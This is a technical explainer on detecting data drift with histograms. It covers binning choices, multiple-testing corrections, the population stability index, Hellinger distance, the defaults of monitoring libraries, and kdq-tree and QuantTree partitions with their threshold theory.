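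Their illustration is a Gaussian (normal) distribution whose mean shifts. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation remains 1, the two densities cross at 0.25. The shift lowers the density to the left of that point and raises it to the right. A bin from −0.75 to 1.25 is centered on the crossing, so it holds 66.8% of the probability both before and after the shift, and its PV is zero. Yet its AV is 0.15, out of a total of 0.39 over the whole line. A boundary at 0.25 would remove the cancellation, but placing it there would require knowing the shift in advance.

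Removing offset bins does not by itself preserve the power of a chi-square test. Two bins that meet at 0.25 have no offset margin, but they retain only about 64% of λ for a small shift, as the earlier table of powers shows. The rest is lost because the number of points far out in the right tail grows by a large factor while the number just right of the crossing barely increases, and one bin averages the two. Binning reduces λ unless the probability changes by the same factor everywhere inside each bin.

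To remedy this, Liu and colleagues make the bins as small as the minimum counts allow, reasoning that this makes offset bins less likely. With 2,000 reference points and at least 50 per bin, their algorithm starts from 40 bins. Their reasoning overlooks the noise from the extra degrees of freedom. In the same table of powers, the power against a shift falls from 73% with 5 bins to 33% with 40, although the 40 bins hide almost nothing.

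They also recommend that bins be compact and not straddle the gaps between clusters. The case of two independent normal features shows why compactness helps. Nine equally probable strips that cut only the first feature capture 95% of λ if the shift is along that feature, and none of it if the shift is along the second. A three-by-three grid captures 79% in every direction. With the same samples and size of shift as before, the strips have a power of 63% for a shift along the first feature and 5% for one along the second, while the grid has 54%. Compact bins therefore help when the direction of the shift is unknown, but they are not the best bins for any particular shift.

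Compactness also depends on how one measures distance, and compact bins that ignore correlations between features can do worse than bins that aren't compact. In *Kernel QuantTree*, Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues (2023) built bins from spheres in ordinary Euclidean distance. On a protein dataset with nine features, these bins had an AUC of 0.62, while long, open-ended bins with edges parallel to the axes had 0.90. (The AUC is the probability that a batch with drift gets a higher statistic than one without, so 0.5 is guessing.) The team had already put all the features on a common scale, but Euclidean distance still ignores correlations between them. With a distance that takes correlations into account, the compact bins' AUC rose to 0.99.

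The advice about gaps helps detect drift that moves data from one cluster to another. If 5% of the data moves between two clusters in the same bin, the bin's count stays the same, but if each cluster had its own bin, their counts would change. One bin per cluster can still miss a shift in a cluster's position. One of Liu and colleagues' test sets has four round clusters at the corners of a square whose sides are five standard deviations long, and one cluster moves 0.8 standard deviations towards its neighbour. If each cluster were a single bin, this shift would move only about 1% of the data across a boundary, and the test would have a power of about 6% with samples of 2,000 and 200 points. Their method does better because it also divides the clusters. They acknowledge that offset regions are unavoidable when the direction and size of the drift are unknown.

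### Equal widths or equal probabilities

In one dimension, the bins can have equal width, or their boundaries can be placed at the quantiles of the reference sample so that each bin contains the same number of reference points.

Equal-width bins work badly on skewed data. If a feature follows an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do, the largest of 2,000 reference values will be around eight times the mean. When ten equal-width bins cover that range, the first holds 56% of the data and the last five together hold under 2%, or about three of 200 current points. The test can't detect changes within the first bin, where most of the data lies, and the nearly empty bins on the right still add degrees of freedom. Ten equally probable bins would each have an expected count of 20 current points.

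Zhou gives two further reasons for equal probabilities. The chi-square threshold is then more accurate, and the test is unbiased, meaning that its power never falls below α for any change. NIST goes further and states that equal probabilities generally maximise power. That is too strong. The following figures are for a standard normal feature and small changes, with ten bins in each partition:

| Partition | λ captured, change of mean | λ captured, change of spread | Expected current points in an end bin (of 200) |
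|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 96% | 70% | 20 |
| Equal width (0.66 standard deviations, ends open) | 96% | 92% | 0.8 |
| Two tails of 2.5%, eight equal bins between | 97% | 85% | 5 |

When the spread grows, much of the evidence is in the far tails, and the equally probable partition puts each tail in the same bin as a lot of ordinary data. Equal widths isolate the tails but leave counts far too small for the chi-square threshold. The third partition satisfies the rule of 5 and outperforms the equally probable one on both changes. Kallenberg and colleagues also found that uneven partitions with some small bins in the tails perform surprisingly well. For a single roughly bell-shaped feature, small tail bins are therefore a better default if the current sample is large enough to fill them.

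### Experiments with several features

Boracchi, Cervellera and Macciò (2017), in *Uniform Histograms for Change Detection in Multivariate Data*, compared the two kinds of bins on data with two to five features. They cut each feature into q intervals, with q = 2 or 3, which gives q^d bins. One partition was a regular grid, with an extra bin for points outside it. The other cut each feature in turn at the quantiles of the points in each existing bin, so that all bins ended up with about the same number of reference points. The data were Gaussian, with 1,500 reference points per feature and batches of 150 current points. The researchers generated 100,000 changes for each number of features and held their size constant by a standard measure, a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1. The table gives the median power at a 5% false positive rate. (TV is total variation.)

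| Features | Bins | Current points per bin | Grid, TV | Equal probability, TV | Equal probability, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 38 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 19 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 27 | 5.6 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.4 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.9 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.7 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

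The two TV columns differ only in the bins, so comparing them is fair. Bins with equal probabilities do at least as well in every row. The effect of K depends on the number of features. Finer bins help slightly with three features and hurt with five. With four, they hurt both TV tests but barely affect Pearson's test. Boracchi and colleagues suspect that the finer bins contain too few reference points. With five features, however, each of the 243 bins still has about 31 reference points on average, while the current sample has fewer than one point per bin. The low current counts and the 242 degrees of freedom are therefore at least as likely a cause.

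Even this many bins can be worthwhile, as they were for the second dataset, which had 15,000 reference points, each with five measured properties of proteins. The researchers introduced drift by shifting all the points in a random direction. Going from 32 bins to 243 raised the power of Pearson's test from 0.91 to 0.98, again with batches of 150. The regular grid had powers of 0.11 and 0.16 respectively, since most of its cells held too few points to give a reliable estimate. The researchers did not control the size of these shifts as they did for the Gaussian data, so the powers are not comparable between the two datasets, but K clearly affected power in a different direction.

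Stucchi and colleagues argue that detection depends on the number of current points per bin. They tested every histogram method with 16 bins and batches of 128 points (eight points per bin), then with 32 bins and batches of 64 (two per bin). All methods detected changes better in the first setting, which they take as confirmation. But the settings also differ in batch size, and a smaller batch weakens a test even if the number of bins stays the same. With their 4,096 reference points, halving the batch cuts λ roughly in half. Doubling the bins would reduce the ratio of signal to noise by another 30% if the extra bins captured no more of the change. By this estimate, most of the loss in detection comes from the smaller batch.

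Points per bin can't be the whole explanation either. Doubling both the batch size and the number of bins leaves points per bin unchanged, but it roughly doubles λ and raises the noise only by a factor of about 1.4, so detection should improve. Runs with 16 bins and 64 points, or with 32 bins and 128 points, would separate the two effects.

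## Regular grids and testing one feature at a time

With several features, the easiest partition to draw is a regular grid. If we cut each feature into m intervals, every combination of intervals is one bin, so d features give m^d bins. Four intervals on each of ten features make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 bins. These are the average counts when 2,000 reference points and 200 current points fall on a grid with four intervals per feature:

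| Features | Bins | Reference points per bin | Current points per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 16 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The rule of 5 already fails at three features, and at ten it would require about 5.2 million current points. Cutting each feature only once, at its median, makes 200 current points enough for five features (32 bins) but not for six (64 bins).

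The main obstacle is that points from the two samples rarely fall in the same bin. Memory is a smaller problem, because a program needs to store only the occupied bins. If the ten features are independent and the intervals equally probable, a current point has about a 0.2% chance of landing in a bin that contains a reference point, and in about two thirds of trials the samples share no bins at all. X² is then exactly N + n = 2,200, whether or not the distribution has changed. Real features are usually correlated, which concentrates the points in fewer bins, but most of the grid is still empty.

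### One histogram per feature

The common alternative is to keep a separate histogram and run a separate test for each feature. Ten features with four intervals each need 40 reference counts instead of a million, and every count is large. Casillas, Wang and Yao, in *Concept Drift Detection in Histogram-Based Straightforward Data Stream Prediction*, keep one histogram per feature and class, so the work per point grows only linearly with the number of features. They use 20 intervals and found they needed at least 10. But their detector monitors the accuracy of a simple predictor built from labelled histograms, so that minimum doesn't apply to a chi-square test, which detects an ordinary shift better with three to five intervals.

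Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, ten independent tests at α = 0.05 produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and fifty tests 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so with ten features each test must reach p < 0.005. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so it stays at or below 5% no matter how the features depend on one another. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) chose this correction for that reason in *Failing Loudly*, though they call it conservative. In the extreme case of ten identical columns, the overall false positive rate is 0.5%.

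Correcting the threshold for the number of features reduces each test's power. With five bins, 2,000 reference points and 200 current points, a test on a single monitored feature detects the quarter-standard-deviation shift from the earlier examples 73% of the time. If ten features are monitored and only one shifts, the corrected threshold rises from 9.49 to 14.86 and the power of that feature's test falls to about 41%. With a hundred features, it falls to about 19%.

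The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the d p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i·α/d, and rejects the null hypothesis for the i features with the smallest p-values. This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. If ten features all have p = 0.04 and α = 0.05, Bonferroni rejects none and Benjamini–Hochberg rejects all ten, because 0.04 is below 10 × 0.05/10. The two procedures differ little when only one feature drifts.

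When no feature has drifted, every rejection is false, so a false discovery rate of 5% also means a 5% chance of any alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg raises an alarm whenever Bonferroni does, and sometimes in other cases too. However, its guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which may not be true for a table of related features.

### Categories, missing values and repeated values

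The categories of a categorical feature, such as a customer's country, serve as its bins. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, the documentation of an open-source monitoring library, advises against the chi-square test when many categories are rare, unless the sample is very large, on the grounds that false alarms are likely. This fits the earlier result that small counts inflate the false positive rate when the reference sample is much larger than the other sample. Columns that work like identifiers are even worse. In Pullu and colleagues' benchmark, they made a per-feature test raise an alarm on every window.

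When the current sample contains a category that the reference sample lacks, Seldon, the company behind the Alibi Detect library, adds a column for it with a reference count of zero. A column with t current points and no reference points adds t·N/n to X², which is 10 for a single point in our example. If there were five categories before, the new column raises the threshold from 9.49 to 11.07, and one record in a new category is enough to exceed it about 90% of the time, even if the other categories have not changed. Such a record is weak evidence of drift, because a value that occurs only once among 2,200 exchangeable points has a 1 in 11 chance of falling in the current sample. It is safer to pool the rare reference categories into an "other" bin in advance, send new categories there, and use a separate alert to report them.

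Missing values are easier to overlook. NannyML drops them, and so does Evidently AI's open-source library, which also compares data column by column. Suppose an application form stops recording income for a random third of customers. The histogram of the remaining incomes keeps its shape, so the income test raises no more alarms than before, even though the model has lost a third of its income values. Evidently AI recommends a separate test on the share of empty values. Missing values can also have their own bin, though this adds one degree of freedom to the test.

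Repeated values can prevent bins from being equally probable. If 60% of customers have no previous loans, the first five of the nine decile boundaries all fall at zero, and no boundary can split the tied customers. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes keeping ties together and accepting unequal bins, which is fine for Pearson's test. For distance measures, NannyML gives each value its own bin if a numerical feature has few distinct values, up to 50, but 50 bins would be too many for a chi-square test with 200 current points.

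### Changes that leave every histogram the same

A more serious weakness of separate histograms is that they record only the marginal distributions. For example, suppose two features start out independent and standard normal, and their correlation then rises to 0.6 while each stays standard normal. The expected counts in each feature's histogram don't change, so each per-feature test raises alarms only at its false positive rate, however many points arrive.

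A joint grid with only four bins detects the change easily. Cut both features at zero. With correlation ρ, the probability that both values are positive is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which is 0.352 for ρ = 0.6. The expected counts for 200 current points are then:

| | Both negative | Only second positive | Only first positive | Both positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
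| Correlation 0.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 70.5 |

If we treat the four original probabilities as known, the statistic at these counts is 4 × 20.5²/50, or about 34, which is above the 5% threshold of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom. If we instead use 2,000 reference points, the statistic is about 31. Each feature alone still has 100 points on each side of zero.

One could test every pair of features this way. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the Bonferroni threshold for 45 four-bin tables is about 16. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, which raises the threshold to about 26. A statistic of 31 still exceeds that, so pairwise grids can detect a correlation change this large. They miss changes that appear only when three features are considered together. Suppose three independent features change so that the third is positive exactly when the first two have the same sign. Each pair still has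 a quarter of the points in every quadrant, but four of the eight bins in the three-feature grid are now empty.

### The population stability index

Banks monitor credit-scoring models with a different summary of the same counts, the population stability index (PSI). Let p̂_k and q̂_k be the proportions of the reference and current samples in bin k. Then

PSI = Σ (q̂_k − p̂_k) · ln(q̂_k / p̂_k)

The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative. For the five-bin example, the PSI is 0.043. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the name and the usual cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis. Under these cut-offs, the bank need not act if the PSI is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. Minitab sets the threshold for severe drift at 0.2. In *Statistical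 Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use such benchmarks without reference to Type I or Type II error rates.

Those rates follow from the chi-square distribution. When q̂_k is close to p̂_k, ln(q̂_k/p̂_k) is approximately (q̂_k − p̂_k)/p̂_k, and therefore

PSI ≈ Σ (q̂_k − p̂_k)² / p̂_k

Pearson's two-sample statistic is N·n/(N + n) times almost the same sum, with the pooled proportion in the denominator. So

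PSI ≈ (1/N + 1/n) · X²

In the example, PSI divided by (1/N + 1/n) is 7.90, close to the X² of 7.69. Without drift, PSI therefore approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, scaled by (1/N + 1/n). *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses this two-sample result to check whether an experiment has assigned its users evenly.

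A fixed cut-off c thus has a false positive rate equal to the probability that the chi-square variable exceeds c·N·n/(N + n). With 2,000 reference points, the approximate rates are:

| Current points | 10 bins, cut-off 0.1 | 10 bins, cut-off 0.2 | 20 bins, cut-off 0.1 | 20 bins, cut-off 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 2.5% | 96% | 45% |
| 200 | 3.3% | 0.003% | 51% | 1% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

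The same cut-off of 0.1 can trigger an alarm almost every time or almost never. With ten bins, a 5% alarm rate requires a cut-off of 0.093 for 200 current points and 0.025 for 1,000.

For small samples, the true rates are higher still. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets per setting, treating the reference proportions as known. With 50 points in ten equally probable bins and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the datasets, compared with the 19% predicted by the chi-square formula. Empty bins are also a problem because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Potgieter and colleagues leave out any bin with no current points, so a bin that falls from 20% of the data to zero adds nothing to the index, although a fall to 0.5% would add 0.72.

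They also count it as a fault that large samples rarely trigger the cut-off. In their simulations with 500 points and a true divergence of 0.1, the PSI reached 0.25 at most 0.03% of the time. This seems less of a fault, because the PSI is close to the true divergence in a large sample, and a bank that sets its cut-off at 0.25 has decided to tolerate 0.1. Whether that is sensible depends on the model. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, see merit in both approaches: rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but the very large samples common in banking make p-values doubtful too. Without drift, the average PSI is about (K − 1)(1/N + 1/n), which shrinks as the samples grow. Minitab suggests larger cut-offs for larger samples because it holds that the PSI tends to grow with sample size, which contradicts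 this formula.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that the user state the tolerance explicitly, as the largest acceptable change in any bin's probability, say two percentage points. The null hypothesis is then that no bin has changed by more than that. They take the threshold for Pearson's statistic from the noncentral chi-square distribution for the worst tolerable change, so the threshold adjusts to both n and K. Like the one-sample chi-square test, their version treats the reference proportions as exact.

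### Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance H compares square roots of proportions:

H² = ½ Σ (√q̂_k − √p̂_k)²

H runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no bin in common, and it stays finite when bins are empty. For small differences, √q̂_k − √p̂_k is about (q̂_k − p̂_k)/(2√p̂_k), so H² is approximately PSI/8. The five-bin example has H = 0.074. A cut-off of 0.1 on H is therefore roughly equivalent to a cut-off of 0.08 on the PSI, and its behaviour depends on n and K in the same way. With 50 bins, 2,000 reference points and 200 current points, noise alone gives an H of around 0.18.

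*Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments* (Ditzler and Polikar, 2011) introduces HDDDM, a stream detector that uses the Hellinger distance. For each new batch, HDDDM builds a histogram of every feature, with as many bins as the square root of the batch size. It computes each histogram's distance from the reference histogram for that feature, then averages the distances over all features. It raises an alarm if this average has changed from the previous batch's, in either direction, by an unusually large amount compared with the changes since the last alarm. After an alarm, the new batch becomes the reference. Otherwise, HDDDM adds the batch to the reference.

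The adaptive threshold avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the design has weaknesses. If only one of d features drifts, averaging across features divides its signal by d but, when the features are independent, divides the noise only by √d. With 100 independent features, the change therefore stands out ten times less. Averaging works better when many features drift slightly. Steady drift can also go undetected, because each batch then adds a similar difference and the threshold is based on those differences. Menelaus, an open-source library that includes HDDDM, stores each feature's distance so that users can find the source of an alarm. It places the bins between the minimum and maximum of the two samples combined, so a single extreme value in the current batch moves every boundary.

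An average of marginal distances cannot detect the change in correlation either. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* cites a survey that recommends the Hellinger distance for one or a few features. A joint version for many features would need the frequencies of the full grid, whose number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features.

### What monitoring libraries do by default

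Current libraries mostly reserve the chi-square test for categorical columns. Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* lists different methods for small and large datasets. Above 1,000 reference rows, the library replaces p-values with distances, because Evidently AI considers tiny differences in large datasets statistically significant but often unimportant. Seldon's *Categorical and mixed type data drift detection on income prediction* combines chi-square tests with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test for numerical columns. Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.chisquare* gives Bonferroni as the default correction. NannyML's defaults appear in Nuyttens's *Source code for nannyml.drift.univariate.calculator*. The Jensen–Shannon distance in the table also measures the gap between two histograms, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far values would have to move to turn one sample into the other.

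| Library | Numerical columns | Categorical columns | Alarm for a column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI, up to 1,000 reference rows | KS test | Chi-square test (z-test if binary) | p below 0.05 |
| Evidently AI, above 1,000 | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Distance of 0.1 or more |
| Alibi Detect (Seldon) | KS test | Chi-square test | p below 0.05, divided by the number of features for a joint alarm |
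| NannyML | Jensen–Shannon distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Distance unusually high compared with the reference data |

NannyML's rule is the most sensible of the distance-based ones because it learns its threshold from reference data. Unlike a fixed threshold of 0.1, the learned threshold reflects the noise that the number of bins and the batch size produce. Alibi Detect applies its correction only when the user asks for one result for the whole batch. Seldon's *Chi-Squared* states that the library makes no correction in its feature-by-feature mode. A user who reads the results for fifty features in that mode should therefore expect two or three false alarms per batch.

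Evidently AI uses a different rule for the dataset as a whole, reporting drift when at least half the columns have drifted. With ten independent columns tested at 5%, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.006%. But even a complete change in four of the ten columns would not by itself trigger the alarm.

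## Tree partitions: kdq-trees and QuantTree

A regular grid makes the same cuts everywhere, including in regions with no data. A tree splits one region at a time and can stop where few points remain, so the number of bins need not grow exponentially with the number of features. The kdq-tree splits each box at its midpoint. QuantTree instead splits off a fixed share of the reference points with each cut, so the alarm threshold can be determined in advance.

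### The kdq-tree

Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues introduced the kdq-tree in the 2006 paper *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, as a compromise between the quadtree and the k-d tree. A quadtree halves a box along every feature at once, which produces 2^d smaller boxes for d features. A k-d tree cuts one feature at a time, but its boxes can become very thin slices. The kdq-tree also cuts one feature at a time, but always at the midpoint of the box.

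The procedure first rescales the features so that all the data lie in a unit cube. It then halves the cube along the first feature, halves each half along the second, and so on, returning to the first feature after the last. A box stops splitting when it holds fewer than τ reference points or when all its sides have reached a minimum length δ. The defaults were τ = 100 and δ = 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth of the original side. No side of a box is more than twice as long as another, and the number of boxes grows only linearly with the number of features and of reference points.

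Dasu and colleagues compared the two samples with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance:

D = Σ p̂_k · ln(p̂_k / q̂_k)

Here p̂_k = (R_k + ½)/(N + K/2) and q̂_k = (C_k + ½)/(n + K/2), where R_k and C_k are the reference and current counts. The added halves prevent division by zero when a box is empty. When p̂_k and q̂_k are close, D is about half of Σ(p̂_k − q̂_k)²/q̂_k, so multiplying D by 2N·n/(N + n) gives roughly Pearson's X².

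They set the threshold with the bootstrap. They drew 500 pairs of artificial windows from the observed bin proportions, computed D for each pair, and took the value that only 1% of the pairs exceeded. The real window slid forward one point at a time, and they raised an alarm only if D stayed above the threshold for 5% of the window's length, or 500 points in a row for a window of 10,000.

They tested the method on streams of five million points with two normally distributed features. The distribution changed 99 times in each stream. In one stream only the correlation changed, by 0.1 to 0.2 each time, so tests on each feature separately would have had no power. The detector caught 97 changes on time and one late, missed one, and raised four false alarms. When the changes were half as large, it missed 38. Raising the nominal significance level from 1% to 5% increased the false alarms in the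 first stream from 4 to 26. These counts don't show whether a single test had a false positive rate of 1%, because neighbouring windows share almost all their points and the 500-point rule suppresses brief threshold crossings.

A tree can also help locate a change, because every box has a count, including the large ones that were split later. Any box and everything outside it form a two-bin histogram, which can be used to compute how much the two samples differ there. Dasu and colleagues tried this on 10,000 normally distributed points followed by 10,000 more with half of those inside a circle removed. A map of the values for boxes eight levels down the tree clearly showed where points had been removed.

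### Thin counts in a kdq-tree

A chi-square test on these boxes can run into very small counts. The original rule keeps splitting a box until its count falls below τ but sets no minimum, so a midpoint cut can leave one side almost empty. Boracchi and colleagues, in the QuantTree paper, and Liu and colleagues both describe the kdq-tree as ensuring a minimum number of points per box, which the original rule does not do.

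A box with 100 reference points has to split, and the halves might get 98 and 2. With 2,000 reference points and 200 current points in total, the expected current count in the second half is about 0.2, and two current points there would add about 8 to X². Nearly empty boxes are common when features are correlated, because the data lie along a diagonal and midpoint cuts create nearly empty corners. Even a box with 49 reference points has an expected current count of 4.9, just short of the rule of 5.

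One remedy is to merge a box that holds few reference points with its neighbour from the same split, using only the reference counts to decide. The bootstrap avoids the chi-square approximation, but it has to be repeated for each new reference sample. On a Pentium 4 computer, Dasu and colleagues needed about 4.5 seconds to build the tree and compute its threshold for 10,000 points with four features, and 0.014 milliseconds to process each later point.

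### Building a QuantTree

QuantTree fixes the number of reference points in each bin and lets the boundaries fall wherever they must. The user chooses K and a target probability for each bin, usually 1/K. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the d features at random.
2. Sort the reference points that do not yet have a bin by that feature.
3. Toss a coin to choose the low or the high end.
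4. Cut off the tail that contains the required number of points, L = N/K for equal bins. This tail, within the space still undivided, is the next bin.

After K − 1 cuts, whatever remains is the last bin. Here is a small case with 12 reference points, two features and four bins of three points each:

| Feature x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
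| Feature y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

Suppose the first draw is the low end of x. The three smallest values are 1, 2 and 3, so bin 1 is the region x ≤ 3. The second draw is the high end of y. The three largest values of y among the nine remaining points are 12, 11 and 9, so bin 2 is the region y ≥ 9 with x > 3. The point (3, 10) is not counted here because it already belongs to bin 1. If the third draw is the high end of x, the three largest values among the six remaining points are 11, 10 and 8, so bin 3 is the region x ≥ 8 with y < 9. Bin 4 is the remaining region, 3 < x < 8 with y < 9.

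A new point goes through the same questions in the same order. The point (2, 11) lands in bin 1, although its y value is above 9. Suppose eight current points fall into the four bins with counts 1, 4, 1 and 2. The expected count is two per bin, so the one-sample Pearson statistic used by QuantTree is (1 + 4 + 1 + 0)/2 = 3.

Building the tree takes about K·N·log N steps, regardless of the number of features. The tree is unbalanced because each cut splits off a single bin. With 32 bins, a new point may need 31 comparisons, rather than the five needed in a balanced tree. *QuanTrees* (Boracchi, 2024) lists this as a limitation, though most monitors can easily handle 31 comparisons per point.

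### Why the threshold does not depend on the data

The main theorem about QuantTree is that, without drift, the distribution of any statistic computed from the bin counts depends only on N, n and the target probabilities, not on the number of features, their correlations or the shape of p₀.

The proof starts with a single cut. Let Z be the chosen feature and F its cumulative distribution function under p₀. If Z is continuous, F(Z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so applying F to the N reference values gives N uniform random numbers in the same order. The low tail ends at the L-th smallest reference value, and its true probability is F at that value. This probability is therefore the L-th smallest of N uniform random numbers, whatever F is.

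The distribution of that number is easy to find. For it to lie near u, L − 1 of the uniform numbers must fall below u and N − L above it, so its density is proportional to

u^(L−1) · (1 − u)^(N−L)

This is the Beta distribution with parameters L and N − L + 1. By symmetry, a high tail has the same distribution. With 4,096 reference points and 128 in the tail, the true probability averages 0.0312, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. (The 2018 proof writes the inverse of F where it needs F itself. *Kernel QuantTree (Supplementary Material)* (2023) gives a correct version.)

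Given where the first cut fell, the N − L₁ points beyond it are independent draws from p₀ restricted to the remaining region, so the same argument applies to the second cut. Let s₂ be the share of the remaining probability that falls in the second bin. It has a Beta distribution with parameters L₂ and N − L₁ − L₂ + 1, wherever the first cut fell and whichever features the algorithm picked. So s₂ is independent of s₁, the probability of the first bin, and each later share is independent of those before it.

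The true probability of bin k is its share of what the earlier bins left over:

p_k = s_k · (1 − s₁) · (1 − s₂) ⋯ (1 − s_(k−1))

The share for the last bin is 1. Once the bin probabilities are fixed, the counts of the n current points are multinomial. Neither p₀ nor d appears at any stage, which proves the theorem.

The bin probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for K positive numbers that add up to one. Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi (2022), in *Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams using QuantTree*, proved that its parameters are the reference counts of the bins, with 1 added to the last bin's count. Intuitively, the extra 1 arises because 12 points on a line leave 13 gaps, and a new point is equally likely to fall in any of them. In the small example, bins 1 to 3 contain three gaps each and bin 4 contains four, so their expected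 probabilities are 3/13 and 4/13 instead of 1/4. With thousands of reference points, the difference is negligible.

### Repeated values break the argument

The proof requires continuous features, because with ties F(Z) is no longer uniform. Consider again a table in which 60% of customers have no previous loans. Suppose the algorithm builds 32 bins and picks the low end of this feature first. The cut falls at zero, and the bin takes in 60% of the customers, but the algorithm still records its share as 1/32. In a batch of 64 current points, the bin has an expected count of 2 but receives about 38. This bin alone adds about 648 to a statistic whose threshold is 46, so the detector will raise an alarm on every batch.

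Recording the true share of 60% would prevent this, but then the bin sizes would depend on the data and the published threshold would no longer apply. The usual solution is to break the ties by adding a little random noise to the feature, as Boracchi and colleagues did for two of their four real datasets. The current points need the same kind of noise. The theorem then holds for the noisy data, but a cut through the zeros splits identical customers at random, so it adds a degree of freedom but no information.

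The noise also has to be small compared with real differences. Stucchi and colleagues call their noise negligible, and they used a level of 0.001 for most of the standardised datasets that needed it. For two forest cover datasets, however, they used 0.1, which is large enough to blur fine detail.

The theorem also assumes independent points, so near-duplicate records make the simulated threshold too low, just as they do the ordinary one.

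### Simulating the threshold

Since the distribution of the data does not matter, one can simulate from the easiest one. Boracchi and colleagues draw N numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, build a QuantTree on them, draw n more, and compute the statistic. They repeat this 2.5 million times and take the smallest threshold that at most a fraction α of the values exceed. The threshold applies to any number of features. With Frittoli and colleagues' result, one can skip the tree and draw the bin probabilities directly from the Dirichlet distribution, then the counts from the multinomial. They use this shortcut to set thresholds for an online version.

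For the 12-point example, one can compute the threshold exactly. In one dimension, there are 125,970 ways to interleave 12 reference points with 8 current ones, all equally likely without drift. The statistic is at least 12 in 5,820 of them (4.6%) and at least 11 in 10,860 (8.6%). For α = 0.05, the threshold is therefore 11, and the test raises an alarm only when the statistic exceeds it. With the ordinary chi-square threshold for four bins, 7.81, the false alarm rate would be 13.7%.

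With larger samples, the ordinary chi-square threshold is much closer to the published one. The table compares the published thresholds with the chi-square quantile and with that quantile multiplied by 1 + n/N, which corrects for sampling error in the reference sample. Both pairs of sample sizes have n/N = 1/64.

| Bins | α | Chi-square quantile | Quantile × (1 + n/N) | Simulated, N = 4,096, n = 64 | Simulated, N = 16,384, n = 256 |
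|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.05 | 45.0 | 45.7 | 46 | 45.75 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54 | 53.25 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 64 | 62.75 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 154 | 157 | 156 | 157 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 167 | 170 | 172 | 171 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 182 | 185 | 192 | 187 |

At α = 0.05, the correction accounts for nearly all of the difference between the ordinary and the simulated thresholds. The rest is due to rounding, because with 64 points in 32 bins the statistic is always a whole number, and 46 is the smallest threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. Simulation matters more when α is small and the bins hold few points. With an average of half a current point per bin and α = 0.001, the simulated threshold is 192 and the corrected quantile is 185.

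A larger n/N would widen the gap between the ordinary threshold and the correct one, as in any one-sample test, but the two-sample version of Pearson's test already corrects for this. With adequate counts, one can apply it to QuantTree bins using the ordinary chi-square threshold, without simulation.

The guarantee holds α only as an average over possible reference samples, because the simulation draws a new one every time. A monitor keeps one reference sample, perhaps for years, and its bins have fixed true probabilities that may be unusually far from 1/K. With n/N = 1/64, the false positive rate varies by only about 0.2 percentage points between reference samples. With n/N = 1/2 and 32 bins, it would range from under 1% to about 16%, with an average of 5%.

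### False positives in experiments

Boracchi and colleagues checked the thresholds on normally distributed data with 2, 8, 32 and 64 features and on four real datasets with 9 to 50 features. They used the sample sizes and numbers of bins in the table above, a target of 5%, and 100 batches without drift for each reference sample. They compared the simulated threshold for Pearson's statistic with the ordinary chi-square threshold, and the one for total variation with a threshold bootstrapped from the reference sample.

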